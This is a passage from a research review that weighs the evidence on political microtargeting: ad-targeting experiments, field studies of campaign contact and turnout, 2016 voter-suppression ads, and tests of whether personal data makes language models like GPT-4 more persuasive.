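The second phase was necessary because the ad that scores best in a test usually owes some of its score to luck, and picking a separate winner for each kind of person creates more chances to choose an ad that was merely lucky. Jacobs-Harukawa ran into this problem while planning the 2020 election experiment. *Supplementary Information to Does Micro-targeting Work?* describes a simulation of a targeted campaign that used data from earlier ad experiments. The simulation predicted a gain of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but the same model had both chosen the ads and predicted their results.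 In the real experiment, the gain was about 0.2 points among unaligned voters who had not yet voted, and there was no clear gain overall.

The 70 percent in the Tappin study is a ratio, so its size in percentage points depends on how much the ads moved people in the first place. By Druckman's account, targeted ads also had three times the effect of an arbitrary ad, so the best single ad had 3 / 1.7 = 1.76 times the effect of an arbitrary one. Here is what those ratios would mean for ads of different strengths, in percentage points:

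| Arbitrary ad | Best single ad | Targeted ad | Targeting gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 9 | 3.7 |

The sample size gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If the second phase had four groups of about 1,250 people, and half of them said yes to a yes-or-no question about the policy, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 4 points. A finer scale and adjustments for people's politics might reduce it to 2 points. In the middle row of the table, the gain could then plausibly be from 0.5 to 4.5 points, or 14 to 130 percent of the best ad's effect. For either policy alone, with half as many people, the range would be wider.

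Most of targeting's advantage came from one of the two policies, and targeting achieved much less on the other. A campaign cannot know in advance which of the two its own issue will resemble.

Extra attributes may have added little because people who share a party respond to these ads in much the same way. Or there may have been further differences that the model had too little data to detect. If each attribute splits people in two, four attributes create 16 groups, where one attribute creates 2. Each group then has an eighth as many people, and estimates for it are nearly three times as noisy. Someone with millions of responses might gain more from the extra attributes.

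Rand points out that political campaigns rarely have that kind of data. Facebook can see whether someone bought a product and keep adjusting who sees the ad, but a campaign seldom learns what a voter thinks or how they voted. The finding therefore weakens the case for a campaign with ordinary resources to buy detailed personal data. In 2020, 31 states recorded party affiliation when people registered to vote.

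Tappin and colleagues also tested a scenario in which the model chose which policy to discuss with each person, rather than which ad to show for a given policy. Targeting had a smaller advantage there, possibly because some policies are easier to sell to almost everyone, so the same ad is best for most people. MIT News describes choosing among policies as less common, though a party with a long manifesto routinely has to do it.

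### Presidential ads in 2016

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck had earlier found little sign that campaign ads affect different people differently. For *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020), they tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, people in a new sample of Americans each watched either one or two current campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then answered questions about the candidates.

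On average, an ad moved people's opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a plausible range of −0.7 to 2.1. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. Ads had similar effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and on people inside and outside the battleground states.

Such uniform results are weaker evidence against a benefit from targeting than they appear, because two parties can respond equally on average and still respond best to different messages. In the earlier example with messages A and B, the groups' average responses differed by only half a point, yet perfect targeting gained a full point.

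A better test is whether effects vary across all the combinations of ad, party and type of state. For opinions of the candidates, they did. If the effects had been equal, chance would have produced at least this much variation only 2 times in 10,000. For voting intentions, the paper gave this probability as 0.96, which would mean that the effects varied less than chance alone would usually produce. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects it to 0.0961. That is still above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the conclusion stands, but it gives much less support to the idea that all voters respond alike.

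The study also could not reliably detect small differences. It estimated that an ad's effect on votes differed by 1.1 points between Democrats and Republicans, with a margin of error of about 2 points. If Tappin's ratios applied to an average ad effect of 0.7 points, targeting would add 0.9 points, which the study could easily miss. Coppock and colleagues say only that their results exclude large effects, not that every ad works equally well on everyone.

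### Anti-Biden ads in 2020

Jacobs-Harukawa's experiment gave a more encouraging result for targeting. An ordinary model from a free software library used nine facts about each person, including age, income, party and interest in the news, to choose among five real Trump campaign ads. One showed Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden mocking people like the viewer, and another warned that Biden would take the viewer's guns. The others were about alleged corruption by Biden's son, Biden's remark about Black Trump supporters, and neglected veterans.

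Among unaligned people who had not yet voted, targeting lowered the intention to vote for Biden by 7.1 points and raised the share who disliked him by 8.7 points. Jacobs-Harukawa calculates that the change in voting intentions would have flipped Arizona, where 35 percent of registered voters were unaligned and Biden won by 0.3 points. The calculation assumes, as Jacobs-Harukawa acknowledges, that all registered voters vote, that people do what they told the survey they would, that the effect doesn't fade, and that there are no opposing ads.

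The estimates are also very imprecise. The effect on voting intentions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 13.8 points, and the effect on dislike from 1.3 to 16.1. Under a different standard statistical model, the voting result falls just short of significance. Jacobs-Harukawa tested three outcomes in each of three groups (Democrats, Republicans and the unaligned). Nine independent tests like these would produce at least one false positive more than a third of the time. People over 65 made up less than 2 percent of the sample, though they vote in large numbers.

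More importantly, the experiment compared matched ads with random ones and had no group that saw the best single ad. Jacobs-Harukawa's estimate that 98 percent of the effect came from matching suggests that sending everyone the best ad would have done little better than sending ads at random. But that is partly because of how the ads were selected. A panel of ten doctoral students helped pick five that clearly suited different audiences and were unlikely to outperform one another. Few campaigns have five equally good ads for five different audiences. When one ad is clearly stronger than the rest, more of the benefit comes from finding that ad.

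### Why the results differ

Jacobs-Harukawa suggests that Coppock and colleagues found little variation because party was the only personal characteristic they examined closely, whereas the 2020 model could search through combinations of nine. That explanation doesn't fit well with the Tappin study, where using one characteristic worked as well as using several. If knowing someone's party is enough to choose a better ad, Coppock and colleagues should have found signs of it when they compared parties.

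A more likely explanation is that the studies dealt with different subjects. By the autumn of 2016, Americans had been hearing about Clinton and Trump for decades, so one more ad could tell them little. Far fewer people would have had settled views on the details of an immigration bill or on universal basic income. An ad on either subject can give people a reason they had not considered, and which reasons convince them may well depend on their politics.

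Evidence from the 2020 election supports this. Jacobs-Harukawa cites work by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who found that messages about Trump all had the same small effect, while the effects of messages about Biden varied widely. Both men were running in the same race, but voters had spent four years forming opinions of Trump as president. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* reports a similar pattern in research on television ads from 2000 to 2018. The ads had larger, though still small, effects in contests such as House elections than in presidential ones.

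The 2016 data are less clear. In one of the analyses by Coppock and colleagues, the effect of ads on voting intentions fell by about 0.9 points a month as the campaign went on, as one would expect if voters were making up their minds. But ads in the general election moved opinions of the candidates slightly more than ads in the primaries did, which is the opposite of what familiarity predicts. (That difference was not statistically significant.)

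The choice of ads probably also matters. Coppock and colleagues chose theirs based on campaign spending and news coverage, which favours ads for a broad audience. Jacobs-Harukawa deliberately chose ads for narrow audiences. A campaign that only makes broad ads will see little variation in how people respond, and may conclude that targeting is useless without ever having tried ads made for narrow audiences.

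### A British test in 2025

More recent evidence favours the broad message. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) split a message about climate policy into parts rather than choosing among finished ads. The parts included an emotional opening, a promised benefit and a policy for each of several sectors, which gave thousands of possible combinations. In March 2025, a representative sample of British adults chose between pairs of these messages. The researchers used the choices to assemble the most popular parts into one message for everyone, and to train a model to assemble a different message for each individual.

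They then tested both on new people. In the group that saw no message, 42 percent supported net zero policies. The message for everyone raised support by about 9 points, to 52 percent after rounding, which was clearly more than the individual messages did. The individual messages did better only among people who already favoured climate action.

Perfect targeting would have done at least as well as the broad message, so the model must often have picked the wrong message. Such mistakes are easy to make with thousands of combinations and only a few answers from each person, whereas the broad message was based on everyone's answers together. The model was also trained on which messages people preferred, not which ones changed their minds.

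Part of the 9 points may reflect a difference in the policies people were judging rather than persuasion in the usual sense. The winning message offered tax incentives and public investment instead of bans and tax rises, so its readers may have been supporting a more attractive set of policies than the control group had in mind. A real campaign can only promise those policies if it intends to deliver them.

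Showing people messages that the model predicted they would dislike lowered their support by more than showing them messages it predicted they would like raised it. Sorace and colleagues worry that this gives campaigns against climate policy an advantage, because these campaigns could show each voter the measure that voter likes least.

Experiments with AI-written messages had similar results. Neither *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* nor *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found a clear advantage for tailored messages over a good generic one.

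### Why both sides cite the 70 percent

People who think microtargeting is powerful can point to its advantage over the best single ad, which is the toughest comparison. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* lists a result of "up to 70% better" than the best non-personalised message among its evidence that narrowly targeted ads work. That figure alone doesn't show that the advantage came mainly from one policy, that targeting by a single attribute was enough to produce it, or that it shrank in another scenario. The people in Tappin's study had also answered questions about themselves and agreed to watch the ad, whereas a campaign that uses proxies has to guess people's attributes and can't be sure they will watch.

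Sceptics emphasise that targeting on more attributes added nothing. Sorace and colleagues cite the Tappin study when they write that earlier research had not found microtargeting to be uniquely powerful. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* makes the broader claim that microtargeting rarely beats the best single message, which is hard to reconcile with Tappin's main result.

Some sceptics also argue that campaigns would gain more by finding better ads than by targeting them. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reanalysed data from Simchon and colleagues' study of openness and found that ratings differed far more from ad to ad than between matched and mismatched versions. This is a good argument against matching ads to openness, but it does not apply to the Tappin study. By the ratios in the table above, finding the best single ad accounts for about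 two-fifths of the improvement over an arbitrary ad, and targeting accounts for the rest.

A campaign has to test its ads to know which one is best overall or which is best for which voters. Stafford cites research by Broockman and colleagues in which political professionals were no better than the public at predicting which messages would persuade people, and did not agree with one another.

Much of the disagreement is about what "microtargeting" means. The Tappin study is evidence that it can work well if the term includes showing Democrats and Republicans different ads. The study found no benefit from adding more detail about each person, as Cambridge Analytica claimed to do. Rand told MIT News that campaigns may be wasting persuasive power if they don't target, but also that targeting is "clearly not mind control".

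## Do targeted campaigns change votes and turnout in real elections?

Field experiments in general elections have found that campaign ads, mail and visits change very few votes, and that even a large digital campaign barely affects turnout on average. Targeting has helped in a few cases, usually after a campaign ran an experiment to find out who would respond. The main evidence for a large effect concerns ads discouraging people from voting in 2016. Nobody randomly assigned those ads, so other differences between people who did and didn't see them may explain some or all of the result.

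### How much campaign contact changes votes

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field studies with nine of their own. Real campaigns sent mail, phoned voters, knocked on doors or ran ads, and in most of the studies the people they contacted were chosen at random. Because the ballot is secret, most outcomes come from surveys asking voters whom they supported. A few experiments instead compared official results between precincts, and their average effect was −0.02 percentage points.

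Kalla and Broockman's best guess from existing studies is that contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800. They think the evidence allows for one in 175 at most. When they added their own experiments, the average effect of phone calls and face-to-face conversations was 0.58 points, with a plausible range from −0.5 to 1.7.

Campaigns did seem to persuade people earlier in the year, but the effect wore off. Four experiments measured this, all with surveys. These are the effects in percentage points:

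| Type of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none of the others are. The television ads lost their effect within a week. The effects found in survey experiments on targeting may not last either, since nearly all of those experiments measured people's reactions immediately.

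Kalla and Broockman think campaign contact fails to persuade voters in general elections because by election day most have heard the arguments and can rely on party labels. Contact had clear effects in primaries and ballot measure votes, where voters have no party labels to go by. Working America, the labour group that ran the canvassing in their own experiments, raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. The group could evidently persuade people, so incompetent canvassing doesn't explain its failures in general elections.

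But most of these experiments tested a single contact, and few tested television or online ads. Many contacts could have a meaningful combined effect even if the effect of each one is too small for these experiments to detect.

### Finding the voters who will respond

The exceptions in general elections all involved careful targeting. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and sent mail only to those who shared its position. The mail told them that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights, which many had not realised. It moved their stated vote by 3.9 points (plausible range 1.2 to 6.6). This method works only on people who answer the survey, and it requires an incumbent whose position would surprise his supporters.

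In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters moved towards the Democrat, but white voters moved away from him. Working America had not expected this, and it removed many white voters from its list after seeing the results. Choosing the recipients mattered a great deal here, and it could be done using only race, which North Carolina lists in its public voter file.

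Kalla and Broockman report larger gains from this approach in a plain-language summary, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*. Using early experiments to choose whom to canvass gave Working America 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. They report 9.3 more in another state's Senate race.

Kalla and Broockman are more cautious in their journal article. They estimate that the retargeted canvassing had an effect of about 2.8 points in Ohio's presidential race, with a range from 0.3 to 5.2, and they report no significant effect in either of the Senate races they cover. These estimates come from comparing how opinions changed among people who did and did not talk to a canvasser, rather than from random assignment. The researchers warn that all three exceptions could be flukes.

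### What testing ads in advance is worth

A campaign can also use experiments to find a better ad to show everyone. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 survey experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through a testing company, Swayable, in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video ads and about 500,000 people. The dataset includes every experiment that met the researchers' criteria, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

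People watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. These are the effects on their answers, in percentage points:

| Election | Average ad | Spread between ads (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

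(The paper's text gives the first spread as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.)

The ads' effects typically varied by about half the average effect. If ad effects follow a bell curve, a campaign that made ten ads and knew for certain which was best would get about 1.8 times the effect of an average ad. Tappin and colleagues' study of targeting found a similar advantage for the best single ad over an arbitrary one.

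Campaigns have difficulty picking the best ad without a test, even when they know what worked last time. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as a negative tone, an angry appeal or new facts about the candidate predicted an ad's effect. Most of the patterns they found in one kind of election did not hold in the others.

To estimate the value of testing ads, they simulated a Senate campaign that gains one vote for every $200 it spends on untested advertising. Each new ad costs $15,000 to make, and each survey participant costs $2.50. The simulated campaigns did best when they spent 10 to 13 percent of their media budget on making and testing ads. With a budget of $1 million, testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 the campaign would have won without it. With $5 million, testing added 15,197 votes to the original 25,000. Richer campaigns gain more because they can test more ads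 and then show the best one to more people.

These votes are simulated, and the simulation assumes that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and a real campaign. Hewitt and colleagues put the shrinkage at about a hundredfold, so an effect of 1.5 points in a survey becomes 0.015 points in the campaign. If some ads lose much more of their effect than others, the ad that does best in the survey may not do best on television. Nobody has directly tested the assumption of equal shrinkage. Several of the researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells these survey tests.

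### A digital campaign aimed at two million voters

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an entire campaign, which addresses the common objection that field experiments test too little advertising to matter. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on online ads for Joe Biden and against Donald Trump in five battleground states. It used models to score every voter on how likely they were to support Trump and how likely they were to vote. It then advertised to people in the middle of both scales, most of whom followed politics little or were unlikely to have a degree.

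Acronym kept a random group of these voters off its lists. Facebook could find about 60 percent of the others, who received an average of 754 ads each. The researchers then looked up two million people in public records to see who had voted, so they did not have to rely on self-reports.

The estimated effect of the ads on average turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant, and the fall among Trump leaners alone could easily be due to chance. The researchers compared people by their Trump scores because they lacked party registration for 72 percent of the sample. They made that choice after seeing data on early voting but before seeing the final turnout.

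The ads reached only some of the people on Acronym's list, so the effect on those who received them was probably larger, at about 1.2 points (0.7 divided by 0.6). That is still small for hundreds of ads per person. The ads may also have changed votes, but turnout records can't show whether anyone switched candidates. The experiment also couldn't measure how much Acronym's targeting added, because it didn't send the same ads to randomly chosen voters.

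*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or political knowledge, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately.

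That result is weaker evidence against targeted persuasion than it may seem, because most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters and fundraising ads were the most common kind. Small effects could also be worth paying for. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, the data are compatible with up to 30 net votes per extra $1,000 of advertising, compared with about 6 for television in earlier research.

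### A postcard experiment in Utrecht

Nearly all of this research is American, but Dobber (2020), in *Data & Democracy*, describes a small field experiment around the March 2018 city council election in Utrecht, where 16 parties competed. The researchers asked residents at their doors which local issues mattered most to them and how likely they were to vote for certain parties. A few days before the election, they mailed some of them a card in the style of the Dutch Labour party, PvdA, about the issue each had rated highest. One card read "Be certain of a safe neighborhood".

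After the election, the 51 people in the card group rated their likelihood of voting PvdA about 1.1 points higher on a 10-point scale than the 35 in the control group, after adjusting for their earlier answers (plausible range 0.3 to 1.9). The votes people reported did not show the same difference, as seven people in the card group said they had voted PvdA, compared with six in the smaller control group. Dobber reasonably points out that with so many parties, someone can warm to PvdA and still prefer another.

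The experiment can't show that matching the issue helped, because the control group got no card. A generic PvdA card in a handwritten envelope might have done just as well. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers sent PvdA cards to people who preferred PvdA to the right-wing VVD, and Dobber describes no such selection for the control group. And 57 percent of the people who should have received a card said they had not seen it.

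### Ads that discouraged people from voting

The strongest evidence that targeted ads can have large effects in a real election comes from the United States in 2016. For *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, published in January 2026, Kim, Dahlke, Song and Heinrich recruited about 13,500 people to use a tool that recorded the ads they saw online during the last six weeks of the campaign. Outside firms then matched the participants to public voting records.

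The researchers looked for Facebook ads that could keep people from voting for the candidate they would otherwise support. They included calls to boycott the election, false information about how to vote, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on the candidate on the viewer's own side. This definition is broad, since an attack on Hillary Clinton or an ad for a minor party may be ordinary campaigning. None of the sponsors had reported their activity to federal election or tax authorities. Some of the ads came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation.

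The targeting used interests, race and place, not personality. One Russian ad that urged Black Americans to boycott the election went to people whose Facebook interests included "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "Malcolm X". Among non-White people, those living in majority-minority counties in battleground states received the most suppression ads. The study doesn't show whether psychological profiles, such as those Cambridge Analytica was selling at the time, would have made the ads more effective.

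Of the people who saw at least one such ad, 65.89 percent voted, compared with 67.75 percent of similar people who saw none. The gap is 1.86 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 3.2 based on the paper's test statistic.

To make the groups similar, Kim and colleagues used entropy balancing, which gives some people in the comparison group more weight than others. Suppose 40 percent of the people who saw the ads are non-White, but only 20 percent of the comparison group are. The method would count each non-White person in the comparison group twice and each White person as three-quarters of a person, so that group would also be 40 percent non-White. It does this for many characteristics at once while keeping the weights as even as possible. Kim and colleagues balanced 35 characteristics, including income, education, party, candidate preference and past voting.

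The adjustment can matter as much as the effect. If turnout in the example is 70 percent among White people and 58 percent among non-White people, and the ads do nothing, turnout in the unadjusted groups will still differ by 2.4 points. Weighting removes that gap because the researchers know everyone's race, but it can't remove a gap caused by something they didn't measure, such as having recently moved house or lost interest in politics.

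### How large was the effect on the people targeted?

Kim and colleagues report much larger differences among the groups that the ads targeted most. Among non-White people in minority-majority counties of battleground states, turnout was 17.3 points lower for those who saw the ads than for those who did not. Barncard's University of Wisconsin–Madison press article, *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, gives a figure of about 14 percent instead. The 17.3-point difference is the better estimate of any effect the ads had, because the other figure compares the same exposed people with unexposed White people in White-majority counties elsewhere, and the two populations differ in ways unrelated to the ads.

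The effect of the ads is still very uncertain. Kim and colleagues note that some of the subgroup estimates are imprecise, although a separate analysis that split the sample gave similar and more precise results. If the two figures come from the same model, unexposed non-White people in the targeted areas voted at a rate about 3 points higher than the White comparison group, even though non-White turnout nationally was about 12 points lower than White turnout. The unexposed people in the targeted areas may therefore have been unusually likely to vote, which would exaggerate the effect of the ads.

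The press article also says the ads may have kept 4.7 million people from voting, a number that appears in the paper too. But 4.7 million is 1.86 percent of about 253 million, roughly the entire adult population of the United States, so the estimate holds only if every adult saw one of the ads.

### Did the ads cause the difference?

Kim and colleagues argue that ads allow a fairer comparison than ordinary posts because exposure to them is free of self-selection. An ad appears because an advertiser targeted the viewer, whereas earlier studies of Russian propaganda looked at people who had chosen to follow or interact with Russian accounts on Twitter.

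This removes only one source of bias. An advertiser can target people interested in Malcolm X only because of their activity on Facebook, and people who spend more time there have more chances to see any ad. Facebook's delivery algorithm could also have skewed who saw the ads, as with the beauty ads. If it showed boycott ads to the people most likely to click on them, those people may already have been thinking of not voting.

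Kim and colleagues checked this in several ways. They estimated how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the result, and their analysis suggested that a difference that strong was unlikely. They also applied their method to turnout in 2012, which the 2016 ads could not have affected, and found little sign of a spurious effect. When they compared only pairs of people who were identical on all 35 characteristics, the gap was larger, at 5.7 points, though few people had such a match.

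Other comparisons weaken the case. People who saw suppression ads had lower turnout than people who saw only other political ads, but the difference was not significant. Their turnout also did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no political ads. These comparisons include fewer people, so a real effect is harder to detect, but they come closer to showing the effect of seeing a suppression ad instead of an ordinary ad or no ad.

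The study also found that people who saw other political ads were more likely to vote. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that suppression ads work differently from ordinary ones. But campaigns often advertise to people they already expect to vote, and when Aggarwal and colleagues and Allcott and colleagues randomly varied who saw political ads in 2020, they found no average effect on turnout. The study's results may therefore partly reflect differences in who gets which ads. The 2020 experiments involved a different election and different ads, so they give reason to doubt the study's findings but don't refute them.

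The turnout data were also less complete than the phrase "actual voting records" suggests. The firms accepted only exact matches on personal details, so a participant without a match might have stayed at home or voted under a slightly different name or address. The researchers used a statistical model to fill in the missing cases. If people who saw the ads were harder to match for reasons other than not voting, and the model did not fully correct for this, their estimated turnout would be too low.

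Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook ads changed turnout enough to affect the 2016 result. The campaign they studied cost about 60 times as much and produced a turnout difference of less than a percentage point. Kim and colleagues studied many sponsors besides Russia, so the two findings don't directly conflict. Kim and colleagues also rightly note that an average can hide a large effect on a small group.

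A real effect of 17 points would still be extraordinary. Working America's face-to-face conversations in North Carolina, which were more effective than most, raised turnout by about 2 points. The average gap of 1.86 points is easier to believe, though it is about as large as the effect of those conversations.

### Why discouraging voters may be easier than converting them

Even if Kim and colleagues' estimates are too high, ads are still likely to affect turnout more easily than vote choice. Switching candidates usually means voting against one's own party, whereas people can stay at home without changing their mind about either party, and many who lean towards a candidate are unsure whether they will vote. Kalla and Broockman found this difference in one organisation's canvassing in North Carolina in a single year, which raised turnout but had no detectable effect on support for the presidential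 or Senate candidates.

A deceptive ad can work even more easily because it doesn't have to weaken anyone's support for a candidate. One social media campaign in 2016 pretended to come from Clinton's side and told people to avoid the queue and "vote from home". Clinton supporters who believed it could have missed their chance to vote. The people behind it only needed to reach Clinton supporters who might believe the ad, and wouldn't have needed to know whether they were anxious or outgoing.

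However, getting an opponent's supporter to stay home changes the margin between two candidates by only one vote, while getting them to switch changes it by two. Ads that discourage voting also need to reach mainly the opponent's supporters, because the sponsor loses votes when its own supporters stay home. Campaigns therefore have a strong reason to target these ads by party, race or neighbourhood, even if more detailed information about each person would not help.

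## Does personal information make language models more persuasive?

Personal information makes language models slightly more persuasive. In the largest experiment, models moved opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale when given no information about the person in advance, and by about half a point more when given some. Most other experiments were too small to detect a gain of that size, and their results range from no benefit to a large but very uncertain one. The newest models in these comparisons date from early 2025.

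### GPT-4 with and without a profile

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts ran an early large test, published in 2024 as *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. In July 2023 they had GPT-4 write 200-word political messages for Americans who had supplied ten facts about themselves, such as their age, religion, occupation and party. For some readers, the prompt contained between one and nine of these facts and told GPT-4 to choose its arguments, tone and style to suit them. For others, the prompt contained false facts or none at all. A control group saw no message. The experiment had 8,587 participants, and these are the effects on their opinions, in percentage points:

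| Issue | Accurate facts | No facts (generic) | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The generic messages were significantly more persuasive than the accurately tailored ones on China and NATO, but not on average. On NATO, messages tailored with accurate facts were nearly six times as persuasive as those tailored with false facts, but still less persuasive than the generic message.

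The paper calls the generic message the "best message", but GPT-4 wrote a new one for each reader, and nobody tested which worked best. It would therefore have been easier for a tailored message to beat these generic messages than to beat the best single message.

Judging by the published p-value, the true average difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6 points in favour of generic messages to 0.8 points in favour of tailored ones. That rules out a large gain from this kind of tailoring but not a small one.

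Adding more facts did not clearly help either. Each additional fact added 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. If every fact adds the same amount, going from one to nine would add about 1 point (plausible range −0.5 to 2.6). A direct comparison of messages based on one fact and on nine also found no significant difference.

Readers hardly noticed the tailoring. Readers of an accurately tailored message were only 4.3 points more likely than readers of a generic one to say their message would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

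Lisa Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, again with GPT-4. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on teachers' political views in the classroom, with 1,819. GPT-4 usually argued against each person's existing view, through a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background and opinions, or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. In one kind it argued directly, and in the other it asked questions meant to help people find their own reasons to change their minds.

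Nearly all of these approaches moved opinions, typically by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation had a clear advantage. The questioning approach was often the weakest. Only the comparison between the two single messages isolates the effect of personal data, because GPT-4 also had information about people's backgrounds when it argued with them in conversation.

Argyle and colleagues also compared the text of GPT-4's tailored and generic messages. The wording differed, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments were much the same, so GPT-4 seems to have used the personal data mostly to change how it presented the case. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could easily have missed a half-point gain from tailoring.

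### The debate experiment and its correction

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known evidence that personal data makes language models more persuasive. In the study, 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

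When GPT-4 had personal data about the people it debated, their odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than for people who debated a human without such data. When GPT-4 did not have the data, the odds were 21.9 percent higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. Human debaters did no better with the data than without it.

Dividing GPT-4's result with personal data by its result without it gives 1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49, or about 49 percent higher odds. The original paper described this difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the p-value to 0.07 in *Author Correction*, citing a calculation error. The plausible range runs from 2.9 percent lower odds to 127.6 percent higher.

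If 30 percent of people ended up agreeing with GPT-4 when it knew nothing about them, odds 49 percent higher would raise that to 39 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 49 percent. The range is wide because only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. A p-value of 0.07 isn't very different from 0.04, so the correction doesn't reverse the result. The estimated effect of personal data is still positive, but it is too imprecise to show that the data helped.

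It is also unclear what GPT-4 did with the personal information. Salvi and colleagues found that its arguments were very similar in style, tone and length with and without this information, but these measures would not show whether it had picked a different argument.

Other researchers have sometimes treated the 81.2 percent as the effect of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as evidence of a consensus on the "decisive role" of personalisation. But the figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has without personal data. The 2026 experiment can't measure the effect of personalisation, because every model it tested produced personalised messages.

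There was little other evidence on debates at the time. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel searched for experiments up to May 2025 that compared models with human persuaders. Of the 12 comparisons they could use, only the one by Salvi and colleagues had a personalised model.

### Donations and replies to abuse

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured what people did with small amounts of real money. Each participant read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. A preview version of GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some suited the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and others suited a different kind of person.

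In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus on average and generic posts 11.1 percent, a statistically significant difference worth about a quarter of a cent per post.

This gain may not have come from the model. The 13.7 percent figure averages results for posts by people and by GPT-4.5. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first, but the human posts were new, and their writers were addressing people like themselves and competing for a prize. The analysis did not find that tailoring worked differently for the two sources, but participants rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts about equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7) and its mismatched posts less so (4.55). Because the bonus was fixed, the experiment mainly measured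 how people divided their money between charities, not whether tailoring would make them give more overall.

In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA2-13B, a small open model from 2023, reply to toxic Reddit comments. Some replies used the preceding conversation, ten of the commenter's earlier posts, or a summary of the commenter's style and interests. Crowdworkers rated replies that combined the conversation with the earlier posts as more persuasive than generic replies, but several other combinations made the replies worse. These ratings don't show how the commenters themselves would have reacted.

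Cima and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bär and colleagues that measured how people reacted to replies to their hateful posts. Replies tailored to a post could make the person who wrote it more toxic, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posts. The replies were based on the post and not on a profile of the person, so this is only indirect evidence about personal data.

### Half a point from tens of thousands of conversations

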